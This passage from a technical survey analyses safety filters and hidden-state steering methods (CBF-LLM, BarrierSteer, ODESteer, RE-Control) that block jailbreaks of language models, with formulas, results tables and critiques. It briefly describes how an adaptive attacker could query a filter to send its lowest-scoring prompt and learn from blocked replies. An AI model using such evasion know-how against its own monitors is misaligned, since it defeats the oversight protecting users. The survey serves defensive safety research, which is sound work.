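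| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 44.7% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| o1 | 49.5% | 38.0% | 19.3% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.7% | 26.3% | 12.3% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |
| Phi-4 | 37.2% | 21.3% | 9.7% | 78.5% | 76.7% | 56.1% |

Hu and colleagues trained the filter only on attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, but it transfers well to other models. It also transfers to attacks it wasn't trained on. When they left two attack methods out of the training data, the filter still reduced those methods' success rates on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5% and from 40.5% to 15.0%.

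The strong results require η = 0.001, and at that setting each model loses 28–30% of its correct MMLU answers. The losses are similar because the filter is the same for every model and doesn't take the answers into account. Hu and colleagues say the losses occur because exam questions without context are unlike anything in the training data. The filter does less damage in conversation. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness over several turns, fall by 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 10, and refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rise by at most 2.2 percentage points.

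Surprisingly, changing the threshold by 0.001 removes another 22 percentage points of GPT-4o's MMLU accuracy, so the risk scores of all those questions must lie within 0.001 of the boundary. The training penalties probably put them there, since they push risks down with a hundred times the weight of the other terms but stop at zero. An operator who wants a compromise between the two settings would have to tune the threshold very finely.

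An outside test, *MultiBreak* (2026), also found a large benefit. On its collection of multi-turn attacks, the filter reduced attack success from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Such comparisons depend on the threshold η. *TRACE* (2026), for example, uses the released filter as a baseline with η = 0, the weaker setting.

Nobody has yet tested the filter against an attacker who tries to evade it. Hu and colleagues report an adaptive attack that raised the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But this attack generated three versions of each question and sent the one with the highest risk score, which the filter is most likely to block. An attacker who could query the filter would send the one with the lowest score. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) also point out in *D-Judge* that when a defence detects and blocks attacks, the attacker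 still learns from each response how well the attack is going and can revise the next question accordingly.

### Compared with correcting hidden states

CBF-LLM checks the text after the model has done all its computation, so the user reads the same text that was checked. With a hidden-state correction, the model still has to turn the corrected state into text, which is why LiSeCo's last-layer corrections could satisfy the probe and still fail to switch the language.

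A token filter can choose only among the continuations that the model already offers. If the acceptable tokens have a total probability of 0.001, rescaling makes each of them a thousand times more likely, including those that fit the sentence badly. The harmful request is still in the cache at the next step, so the filter has to intervene again. A correction at a middle layer, by contrast, changes the whole distribution and alters the cache.

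Checking a hidden state takes much less computation than running a classifier on each candidate token. A linear probe needs one dot product, while CBF-LLM in 2025 ran a second language model as its classifier about 40 to 50 times per token at most settings. Generation still took only 18–24% longer, not far above the 8–17% for LiSeCo, but these texts had at most 30 new tokens. In a long reply, the classifier would have to process the whole text again for every candidate.

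The dialogue barrier takes even less compute, because it runs once per turn and has only 115 million parameters, including the embedding model. It needs neither the chatbot's weights nor its token probabilities, so Hu and colleagues could test it on closed models such as GPT-4o. But it runs before there is a reply to check, and it can only block the question. *One Turn Too Late* describes a later defence that waits for the candidate reply and checks whether sending it would complete what the user needs to cause harm. This check can distinguish a refusal from harmful instructions, which the state of Hu and colleagues' model cannot.

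## What changes when the barrier is a neural network on hidden states?

Like SaP, *BarrierSteer* by Tran and colleagues learns several boundaries between hidden states from examples labeled only safe or unsafe, and it corrects a token's layer-20 state when that state is on the wrong side of one. Each boundary is the set of states where a neural network outputs zero, so unlike SaP's boundaries, it can curve. BarrierSteer computes the correction with a formula, whereas SaP needs 100 steps of gradient descent. The formula also uses the previous token's hidden state, which SaP and LiSeCo do not use. The first version of the paper appeared in February 2026, and a revision in May changed the update rule, the theorem and some of the results.

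### Training the barriers

The training data start from 320 harmful requests, each combined with nine kinds of attack. A HarmBench classifier labels the model's replies, and every token gets its reply's label, as in SaP. For Gemma-2-9B, this gives about 2.08 million safe states and 0.67 million unsafe ones. Tran and colleagues defend the copied labels by pointing out that a token's hidden state also encodes the prompt and the preceding text, so the state at a polite opening phrase may already contain signs of the harmful answer to come.

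By default there are four barriers, b₁ to b₄. Each is a network with four hidden layers that turns the hidden state into a single number. On Qwen2-1.5B they have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than SaP, so a larger safety module can't explain better results. A state is safe if all four numbers are zero or above. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

for each safe example, [−bₖ]₊ added up over all barriers k

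for each unsafe example, λ · [min bₖ + ε]₊

As in SaP's loss, [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero. The margin ε sets how far below zero an unsafe example's lowest barrier value should be, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 1, an unsafe state with barrier values 0.1 and 2 adds 0.6 to the loss, and training lowers only the first barrier. SaP had a rule for spreading unsafe examples over its facets, but this loss assigns each one to whichever barrier is already lowest. Nothing in the loss stops one network from handling nearly all the unsafe examples.

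The loss also doesn't limit how steep the networks are. A barrier value is a classifier's score rather than a distance, and the steepness determines how far a state has to move to change its score by a given amount.

### The correction for one barrier

BarrierSteer treats the change from the previous token's hidden state to the current one, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the input that the model proposes. It then solves the same kind of problem as the safety filter for the cart:

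minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all inputs u

subject to ∇bₖ · u ≥ −α · bₖ for every barrier k

The corrected state is hₜ₋₁ + u. The drift term f has disappeared, because Tran and colleagues assume that the hidden state moves exactly as the input commands. With one barrier, the solution keeps u₀ if it meets the constraint and is otherwise

u = u₀ + (−α · b − ∇b·u₀) / ‖∇b‖² · ∇b

This is LiSeCo's formula with a network's gradient in place of a fixed probe vector. A longer formula covers two barriers at once. The February appendix seems to print it with a sign reversed, since as written it would move the state only when no correction is needed.

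The February version evaluates b at the previous token. The algorithm in the May version evaluates b at the current token and acts only if some barrier is negative there. The table shows the May version applied to a linear barrier with a gradient of length one and α = 0.01.

| b at previous token | b at current token | b after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.406 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.594 |
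| −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, b must rise by at least 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 from its previous value of 0.4. (The February formula gives 0.396.) In the second row, the same rule applies, but b starts from −0.6, so the state remains almost as unsafe as it was. In the third row, b has already risen by 1.4, far more than the rule requires, so BarrierSteer does nothing even though the state is unsafe.

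The original attraction of a CBF was that it slows the state as it approaches the boundary. The last row shows that BarrierSteer doesn't do this. An ordinary CBF with this α would let b fall from 0.4 only to 0.396, but BarrierSteer lets it fall to 0.1. BarrierSteer acts only after the state has crossed the boundary, and then raises b by slightly more than it dropped. LiSeCo also acts only after the crossing, but in the first row it would raise b only to zero.

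### Which previous state?

How long this protection lasts depends on what the program stores as the previous state. Suppose b is 0.4 at one token and would be −0.6 at each of the next three without steering. If the program stores the corrected state each time, the corrected values of b are 0.406, 0.412 and 0.418, and the states stay safe. If it stores the uncorrected state, the values are 0.406, −0.594 and −0.594, so the protection ends after one token.

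In the February text, the corrected state replaces the current one, which suggests the first reading, but the step-by-step algorithm in the May appendix has no line that does this. The experiments fit the first reading better. On Qwen2, α = 0.01 reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 23.89% to 0.66%, which would be surprising if the correction removed only 1% of the violation in most unsafe states. But even a small α could have a large effect, because the networks' gradients need not have length one. If a gradient has length 0.01, raising b by 0.006 takes a push of length 0.6. Determining which reading is correct would require the code.

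### Merging several barriers

Solving for many barriers at once is slow, so the May version by default merges them into one:

B = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + … + e^(−κb_K))

This log-sum-exp formula is a smooth stand-in for the smallest of the K barriers. The exact minimum has a kink wherever two barriers tie for lowest, so it may have no gradient there. For this reason, *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) uses the smooth version to turn several safety requirements into one constraint. According to *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024), the merged value always satisfies

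min b − ln(K)/κ ≤ B ≤ min b

The upper bound means that if B is at least zero, every individual barrier is too. The lower bound limits how overcautious B can be. With 14 barriers all at 0.2 and κ = 10, B is 0.2 − 2.64/10, or about −0.06, so the merged barrier rejects a state that every individual barrier accepts. At κ = 100, B is about 0.17 and the state counts as safe. However, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a larger κ also makes the derivative of the merged function large near the kinks.

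The choice of κ also affects the direction of the push. The gradient of B is a weighted average of the barriers' gradients, with weights proportional to e^(−κbₖ). For two barriers at −0.1 (violated) and 0.3 (satisfied), κ = 10 gives the violated barrier 98% of the weight. At κ = 0.01, the satisfied barrier gets almost as much weight as the violated one.

### What Theorem 1 proves

In February, Theorem 1 stated that a hidden state that starts in the safe set stays there, and that a state outside the set approaches it exponentially. The proof assumed that B is at least zero whenever every barrier is, but in the example with 14 barriers at 0.2, B starts at −0.06. The theorem's condition then only requires B to rise gradually towards zero, so a single barrier could drop slightly below zero while the others rise.

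The May version fixes the proof by using the smaller set where B itself is at least zero. Its guarantee is also much weaker, since it covers one local update instead of all later times. For a state outside the set, the update shrinks the violation to at most e^(−α) of its size. With α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is about 1%. Even if every token reduced the violation by another 1%, more than a third of it would remain after 100 tokens.

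The proof still assumes that the state moves exactly as commanded. At layer 20 this is trivially true, because the controller overwrites the state. Keeping a system in a safe set is difficult when the controller has limited power, as with the car that needed 1.125 metres to stop, but a controller that can put the state anywhere can keep it in any set. For a language model, the difficulty comes at the next token, when the model computes a new hidden state from its cache and the token it has just sampled. The theorem's equation leaves this step out, so it can't be used to predict how large the next correction will be or what text will follow.

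The proof also assumes that b changes continuously, while BarrierSteer takes one finite step per token along a straight line. Let the hidden state be a single number h with b = 1 − h², so that states between −1 and 1 are safe. Suppose the previous state was 0.5, where b = 0.75 and its slope is −1, and the current state is 2 before steering. With α = 1, the February formula lets the state move at most 0.75 from the previous state, to 1.25. The constraint holds, but b is now −0.56 because the formula uses only the slope at the start of the step, and the slope gets steeper along the way.

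In an appendix to the May version, Tran and colleagues say that one update might not bring the state into the safe set and that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. LiSeCo's correction always lands on the permitted side because its boundary is flat. A curved boundary may describe harmful states better, but with this update rule it lacks the one exact guarantee that LiSeCo had.

The abstract of *BarrierSteer* changed accordingly. The earlier version, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, called for "rigorous theoretical guarantees", while the later version, for the ICML conference, makes the guarantees conditional on the learned barriers.

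### Results against standard attacks

The table compares BarrierSteer's average success rate over the nine kinds of attack, on the 80 held-out requests, with those of three other defences. Self-Reminder adds sentences to the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Circuit Breaker trains a small add-on that moves the hidden states of harmful text away from their usual positions. ReFT-r1 learns a single steering direction.

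| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Circuit Breaker | ReFT-r1 | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 12.89% | 9.91% | 12.30% | 0.00% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 20.25% | 30.19% | 37.56% | 0.83% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.06% | 3.22% | 6.70% | 3.43% | 1.28% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 9.08% | 23.88% | 4.17% | 0.66% |

BarrierSteer had the lowest rate on all four models, even when compared with the retrained SaP. The February version, which considered only the two most violated barriers, gave similar rates of 0.00% to 1.09%. Circuit Breaker did not help on Llama2 or Qwen2, but Tran and colleagues trained it for only 150 steps, so it may have been a weak baseline.

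Averages over training runs can hide an occasional failure. On Ministral, the automatic attack AutoDAN succeeded 6.50% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53 points. Since a success rate can't be negative, these figures imply that the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time in one run and never in the other four. Anyone who trains a barrier should therefore test that specific barrier before relying on it.

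The setting of α is also unclear. The May version gives α = 0.01 for its main results, but its comparison of settings lists the same figures for Ministral and Llama2 under α = 0.1. At 0.01, the attack success rate on Ministral is 8.57%. A larger α usually stops more attacks but makes the model less useful. None of these tests used attacks designed to get past BarrierSteer, and such attacks succeed far more often on some models.

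### Combining 14 barriers

If barriers can be combined, an operator could add one for a new kind of harm without retraining the others. To test this, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier on Qwen2-1.5B for each of the 14 categories of harm in the WildGuardMix dataset, then combined them during generation. They used 1,120 new prompts, 80 per category. Without steering, 22.77% of the replies were harmful. They repeated the experiment with linear probes in place of the neural networks.

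| Barriers used | Neural networks | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% |
| All 14, as separate constraints | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| All 14, merged with κ = 0.01 | 0.86% | 2.89% |

Even a single barrier reduced the harmful share to 4.74% on average, and the one trained only on defamation did best, at 2.95%. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 1,120, so Tran and colleagues evidently tested each barrier on the prompts from every category. The barriers therefore seem to respond to harm in general much more than to their own categories, which makes this a weak test of whether specialised barriers can be combined.

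The best result, 0.86%, also relies on a strange setting. With 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, the term ln(K)/κ is 264, so the merged barrier B accepts a state only if the 14 values average at least 264, although they are trained only to reach zero. BarrierSteer still intervenes only when a barrier is negative, but if the values are near zero, the correction then aims to raise B by about 264 in a single step, since α was 1 in this experiment. The push follows roughly the average direction of all 14 gradients and is much larger than the smallest correction that would restore safety.

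When κ was between 2 and 50, so that B was much closer to the true minimum, 7.6% to 9.0% of replies were harmful, which is worse than the average single barrier. Tran and colleagues explain that a small κ takes more of the categories into account. A small κ also makes the push much stronger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The harmful share doesn't measure whether the remaining text was any good, because a harm classifier would also pass gibberish. There is some reason to worry that it wasn't. On Gemma-2-9B, with four barriers and α = 0.2, standard attacks never succeeded at any κ from 1 to 100, but accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was only 44.3% at κ = 1, compared with 71.0% at κ = 100. Even at κ = 1, the margin ln(K)/κ was just 1.4. The 1.82% from enforcing all 14 barriers separately is more convincing, since that method adds no such margin.

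### Does the network help, and does the direction matter?

The networks beat the linear probes under every rule for combining them. The difference was largest with separate constraints, where 1.82% of replies were harmful with networks and 8.87% with probes. Curved boundaries seem to help, but the way of combining barriers mattered at least as much, because merged linear probes did much better than networks under the two-barrier rule. The comparison at κ = 0.01 is also hard to interpret because probes and networks may produce scores on different scales, so the same settings could push the hidden state by different amounts.

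Tran and colleagues also tested whether knowing when to intervene is enough, by using the learned barriers on Gemma-2-9B only to trigger a fixed intervention. Triggered activation addition left the attack success rate at 18.17% and triggered directional ablation left it at 12.50%, while BarrierSteer reduced it to zero. But the same two interventions left it at 19.00% and 13.61% even when applied to every token, so better timing could hardly have made them effective. A fairer comparison would push along a fixed direction just far enough to satisfy the barrier. That would show whether BarrierSteer benefits from changing the direction of its push or only from adjusting its size.

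### ODESteer

Zhao et al. (2026), in *ODESteer*, also connect steering with barrier functions, but they use the barrier as a guide to which way to push. Their starting point is that activation addition, h + αr, looks like one step of the Euler method for the differential equation dh/dt = r. The constant vector r can then give way to a direction that depends on h. They choose the gradient of

b(h) = ln(p₊(h) / p₋(h))

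where p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of hidden states from desired and undesired texts. The barrier is positive where desired texts are the more likely source. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), a survey, describes the method as part of a framework in which many earlier steering methods differ only in their choice of barrier function.

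Activation addition is a special case. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 1 for the desired group and −1 for the undesired group. Then b = 2h, and the gradient is 2 everywhere, so every state shifts by the same amount.

Now suppose both groups are centred on zero, but the desired states have a standard deviation of 1 and the undesired ones 2. The barrier becomes b = 0.69 − 0.375h², with gradient −0.75h. States on both sides of zero should move towards it, which no fixed vector can achieve. From h = 2, where b = −0.81, a single gradient step of size 4 overshoots to h = −4, where b = −5.31, while ten steps of size 0.4 bring the state to about 0.06, where b is 0.69. ODESteer takes several steps and recalculates the direction each time, which reduces the straight-line error that affects BarrierSteer.

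By contrast, ODESteer follows the gradient of b without requiring the state to reach the safe set, as Tran and colleagues point out. It uses the function from control theory but omits the inequality that makes a CBF a safety condition. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* calls such methods "reactive" because they respond to the current state without planning ahead. BarrierSteer doesn't plan ahead either.

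Zhao et al. report improving on the best earlier steering methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA (truthful answers), 2.5% on UltraFeedback (general helpfulness) and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts (toxic continuations). These gains are modest and come from different tasks than BarrierSteer's, so they don't show which method is better against attacks.

An independent comparison is less favourable to activation steering in general. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, including ODESteer and a one-step version of it. Each method had to make replies express a given concept, with up to 500 concepts per test. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects, such as less fluent text or lower accuracy. These tests involved adding a concept to a reply, whereas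 a safety filter has to keep harmful content out when a user is trying to get it. A prompt may be much easier to override in that situation, although Self-Reminder, which is only a prompt, still cut attack success on Ministral from 51.19% to 20.25%.

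## What can be proved for an idealised transformer?

The theorem behind BarrierSteer assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller directs, so the proof ignores the transformer's own computation. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) instead describes the layers by differential equations that include attention and the feedforward step, and lets the controller move only one token. In October 2026, Singh and colleagues extended this method to keep a set distance from toxic text. Neither paper tests a real language model.

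### Tokens on an ellipsoid

As in LiSeCo, depth plays the role of time, but here it is continuous. The equations extend a model from *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), which treats tokens as particles that influence one another. Normalisation, a standard part of transformers, divides each token's vector by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a trained number. The division puts every vector on a sphere and the multiplication stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so tokens can only move along the ellipsoid's surface. Silvestre and colleagues include the feedforward step, which Geshkovski and colleagues left out of their analysis.

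Silvestre and colleagues also add an extra token at the start of every prompt. The controller decides how this first token moves, while the other tokens follow the transformer's equations. A toxicity classifier with a smooth score reads the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. The barrier function is the clearance

h = γ − toxicity score

where γ is now the highest permitted score and h is a single number, not a hidden state. The goal is to keep h at zero or above during each pass from the first layer to the last.

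There is some reason to expect the first token to have a lot of influence. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, report in a survey that with causal attention, where tokens attend only to earlier ones, the first token determines the system's eventual behaviour. In one simplified version, all tokens converge to its position. But this takes many layers, and the result is useless as text. An ordinary model runs its layers once. When the researchers repeatedly fed GPT-2 XL's final hidden states back into its first layer, the output was only "The" repeated by the fourth pass.

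### Why the controller needs a second derivative

An ordinary barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, but here the input does not immediately affect that rate. The last token's velocity depends on the other tokens' positions, not their velocities, so the controller has to move the first token before attention pulls the last token differently. The input therefore appears only in the second derivative of h, which in control theory means that h has relative degree two.

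Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, illustrate the problem with a car that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. Let b be the distance to spare. Its rate of change is the difference between the two speeds, so the accelerator affects b only by changing that rate. Their solution is to define a second function and apply a barrier condition to it:

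b₁ = rate of change of b + k₁ · b

rate of change of b₁ ≥ −k₂ · b₁

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. (The general version allows other increasing functions.) As long as b₁ is not negative, b satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. Xiao and Belta prove that if b and b₁ both start at zero or above, both stay there.

Suppose the car has 10 metres to spare and is closing in at 4 m/s, with both constants at 0.5. Then b₁ = −4 + 5 = 1, and the second condition requires the car to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At 6 m/s, b₁ would be −1, and the guarantee would not apply even with the same 10 metres to spare. A car that can only brake at 1 m/s² can't meet the 1.5 m/s² requirement in the first case. Xiao and Belta reduce such conflicts by scaling down the functions that k₁ and k₂ stand for.

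For the transformer, the second derivative of h has the form D + a·u, where u is the input, D is the second derivative when u is zero, and a measures how strongly the first token's movement affects the clearance. If a is not zero and u is unbounded, there is always an input that satisfies the condition.

### "Almost every" network

Whether a is zero depends on the gradient of the toxicity score and on a matrix M, which describes how the last token's velocity responds to small movements of the first. For one attention head,

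M = p · U · (I + (y₁ − ȳ) · yₖᵀP)

where y₁ and yₖ are the first and last tokens, p is the attention weight that the last token gives to the first, and ȳ is the attention-weighted average of all the tokens. The matrix P combines the query and key weights, and U combines the value and output weights. The identity matrix I accounts for the change in what the first token contributes, and the other term for the change in how much attention it receives. With several heads, the matrices add up.

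Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for any given state, M is invertible for almost every choice of P and U. The determinant of M is a real-analytic function of the weights (a power series describes it near every point). Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, so a single example with a nonzero determinant completes the proof. They take P = 0 and U = I, which makes M a multiple of the identity. They conclude that, for almost every choice of attention weights, any smooth toxicity score gives a second-order CBF if the score's gradient is nonzero outside the interior of the safe set.

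The theorem holds for almost every choice of weights, but it doesn't certify any particular network, because that network could be an exception. Geshkovski and colleagues note that real attention heads use thin rectangular query and key matrices, while the theory uses square ones. Some real architectures are exceptions whatever their weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token can affect the last within a layer only through its 8 keys and 8 values, which total 2,048 numbers, but a hidden state has 4,096, so M can't be invertible. A filter might still work, because it only needs influence along the direction in which toxicity changes, but this theorem doesn't prove that it would.

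Singh and colleagues also point out that the exceptional weights can differ from one state to the next, whereas a filter needs one fixed network to work at every state it passes through. They therefore assume that the first token has full influence throughout some region of states, and propose to verify this for a given network by checking that the determinant of M is never zero there.

That check is not sufficient. Suppose two tokens lie on a circle, separated by an angle φ, the last token attends equally to both, and U = I. Attention then turns the last token towards the first at a rate of ½ sin φ. This rate peaks at 90 degrees, so nudging the first token either way has no first-order effect on it, and a = 0. Yet M is half the identity matrix, so its determinant is not zero. The check fails because it ignores that tokens can only move along the circle.

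Every network in this model has such positions. Wherever the other tokens are, there is some position from which the first token pulls the last one away from toxicity as strongly as it can, and a is zero there. The controller can move the first token at any speed, but it can't make the pull any stronger. If the feedforward step in the example turned the last token towards toxicity at a rate of 0.6, no position of the first token could stop that turn. The maximum pull is also weaker in longer prompts. With attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, it is 0.001 instead of 0.5.

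### Keeping a margin

To keep h above a margin ε, and not just above zero, Singh and colleagues use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as h approaches ε:

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

They can't require V to shrink towards zero forever, because toxicity scores are never negative and h therefore can't exceed γ. Instead they choose a target clearance h_c between ε and γ, and require

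rate of change of V ≤ −β · (V(h) − V(h_c))

where β is a positive constant. This sets a minimum rate of change for h itself:

r(h) = β · (V(h) − V(h_c)) / |V′(h)|

The table uses the settings from their simulation, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2.

| Clearance h | Penalty V | Minimum rate of change of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2.40 | +0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.28 |

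Below the target, the clearance has to rise. Above it, the clearance may fall, but only at a limited speed. This gives the floor

h(t) ≥ min{h(0), h_c}

A pass that starts at 0.2 never drops below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.45 may drop to 0.3 but no further.

The controller enforces the minimum rate in the same indirect way as in the car example. Let s be the actual rate of change of h minus r(h). The controller must satisfy

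rate of change of s ≥ −μ(s)

where μ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Because the second derivative of h is D + a·u, this becomes a·u ≥ c, where c contains all the terms without u. The permitted inputs form a half-space, and the one closest to a proposed input u₀ is

u = u₀ + max(0, (c − a·u₀) / ‖a‖²) · a

This is the same kind of projection as in LiSeCo. When a is close to zero, the correction can become arbitrarily large.

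The floor also requires s to be at least zero at the start. At h = 0.2, the clearance must already be rising at 0.12 when the prompt enters the first layer. The filter can check this in advance, but Singh and colleagues don't address what to do with a prompt that fails. Prompts designed to produce toxic text may be the most likely to fail.

A margin is useful when the size of an error is known. The proof needs a smooth classifier, so a smooth copy may have to replace the real one. If their scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the copy guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. An ordinary second-order barrier on h − h_c, which amounts to a stricter toxicity threshold, also makes h rise whenever it is below h_c, so the floor doesn't depend on an infinite penalty. That barrier requires a faster recovery the further h falls, whereas r(h) shrinks back to zero near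 the margin.

### The disturbance budget

Suppose the first token's actual input differs from the intended one by up to δ. If L is the largest length of a in the region, adding L·δ to c preserves the original floor. Without this adjustment, a lower floor holds as long as δ stays within a limit. For μ(s) = s, the limit is the largest value of r(h) for h between ε and h_c, divided by L. With the settings in the table, this maximum of r(h) is about 0.117. If L were 1, errors of up to 0.1 would lower the guaranteed clearance from 0.3 to about 0.23, for a pass that starts at or above that level.

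The budget covers only errors in the first token's input. Errors in the layer equations matter more for a real language model, because they change h directly and the controller can't cancel them immediately. Singh and colleagues sketch an argument for this case but don't claim a theorem.

### A simulation with two tokens

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens on a circle and one attention head. The toxicity score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction, and the last token counts as safe when it is within 60 degrees of that direction. They ran 150 trials without disturbances and 40 at each level of disturbance.

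| Result | Ordinary second-order CBF | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each trial's lowest clearance | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Trials that crossed h = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Trials that crossed h = 0, disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Trials that crossed h = 0, disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

The larger clearance took 56 times the control effort. Much of the gain may come from the difference in targets, which were a clearance of 0.3 for the new filter and zero for the ordinary CBF. Giving both the same target would be a fairer test.

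Even without disturbances, 1.3% of the trials fell below the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps caused this, because the theorem assumes that the controller updates continuously, but they didn't repeat the test with smaller steps. The first token may also have lost its influence in those trials, since the researchers certified the weights with the determinant check.

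### What the model leaves out

According to *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026), a differential equation describes a real transformer's separate layers well only if each layer's update shrinks in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. If the updates shrink only as 1/√L and the weights are random, very deep networks approach a random process instead. One way to avoid this problem is to build the differential equation into the model. In *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, Jemley (2026) replaced a transformer's middle layers with a continuous block that takes a steering signal. The signal produced the requested sentiment 98% of the time for positive text and 88% for negative.

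The ellipsoid is also a simplification. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) shows that tokens stay on a sphere if the model normalises them after each update. Many models, including the Llama family, normalise before the update instead, so only the tokens' directions move on a sphere, at speeds that depend on the lengths of the token vectors.

Singh and colleagues list causal attention among the features they don't model. This probably doesn't affect the influence result, because the last token attends to all the others with or without causal attention, and Silvestre and colleagues state that their results hold in both cases.

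Sampling is a more serious omission. The proof covers one pass through the layers and doesn't ensure that the next pass, after a token is sampled, starts with enough clearance or with the clearance rising fast enough. The proof also assumes unlimited inputs, and Singh and colleagues don't claim the guarantee for a controller with bounded inputs. They conclude that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models" and leave tests on pretrained models to future work.

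## Is it enough to look one step ahead?

A filter that checks only the next step can fail if the controller is weak. Suppose a safety margin starts at 1 and changes at each step by a velocity that starts at −0.4. The controller can change the velocity by at most 0.1 per step, and the margin must not fall below zero. If the filter waits to brake until the next step would take the margin below zero, the margin first falls to 0.6 and then to 0.2. Braking fully at that point only changes the velocity to −0.3, so the margin drops to −0.1 and finally settles at −0.4. If the filter brakes fully from the first step, the margin falls to 0.7, 0.5 and then 0.4, where it stays.

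At a margin of 0.2 and a velocity of −0.4, the system has not failed yet, but no controller can prevent the failure. Such states belong to the backward reachable tube, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines as the states from which a system ends up in the failure set under any policy. Engineers find the tube by computing a safety value for each state, which is the lowest margin the system will reach under the best possible controller. At a velocity of −0.4, the safety value is 0.4 for a margin of 1, zero for 0.6 and −0.4 for 0.2, so braking must start by the time the margin falls to 0.6.

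A one-step filter works if its barrier function includes the braking distance. When the margin is changing by −0.4 per step, it falls by another 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 under full braking. If b is the margin minus this distance, the filter starts braking when the margin is 0.6 and stops the system at exactly zero. Unlike a barrier that measures only the current margin, a true control barrier function accounts for the braking distance, because some available input must always satisfy its condition.

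The robot-arm experiment of English and colleagues suggests how much lookahead matters. A filter that corrected only the next action avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes and completed the task in 68.1%. Their method, which corrects a predicted path of ten actions, avoided collisions in 82.8% and completed the task in 81.6%. On the longest tasks, the completion rate rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. But their method also corrects the path while the robot's model is still generating it, which lets the model adapt to the correction, so lookahead may not account for all of the improvement.

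### What lookahead is for when corrections have no limit

LiSeCo and BarrierSteer set no limit on the size of a correction, so their one-step constraints can usually be met, apart from the errors that BarrierSteer makes at curved boundaries. A program can also end a chatbot's reply or substitute a refusal, so harm can still be avoided after almost any text that doesn't yet contain a harmful word.

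Lookahead can still make the correction earlier and smaller. If a hidden state scores as unsafe only once the model has begun an insult, the reader may have already seen the start of it, and those words are in the cache. A small correction a few tokens earlier might have led to a different sentence.

SaP and BarrierSteer look ahead in one sense. They give each token the label of its whole reply, so their classifiers also learn to recognise states that precede harmful text. But they don't model how the risk changes from one token to the next.

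### RE-Control climbs a value function

RE-Control, the method of Kong and colleagues, uses a value function V, a small network that predicts from the current hidden state how good the finished reply will be. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores finished replies. Kong and colleagues let the model write several replies to each prompt without steering, then train V to satisfy

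V(hₜ) = average of V(hₜ₊₁) before the end

V(h_T) = reward of the finished reply

so that information about the ending travels back to earlier tokens. During generation, RE-Control starts with a push of u = 0 and repeatedly applies

u ← u + α∇V(h + u)

where α is the step size. It then adds u to the last layer's output. Nothing in this update penalises a long push, so RE-Control relies on taking only a few small steps. In tests with too many or too large steps, the text lost nearly all its coherence.

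RE-Control has no threshold, so it also pushes states whose predicted reward is already high. Because V is an average, a state can have a high value despite a small chance of a very bad reply. Suppose one state leads to a reply worth 10 nine times out of ten and one worth −10 otherwise. Its value is 8, so RE-Control ranks it above a state that always leads to a reply worth 7. V also predicts the reward expected without steering. Control engineers normally alternate between estimating a controller's value and improving it, but Kong and colleagues stop after one round to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

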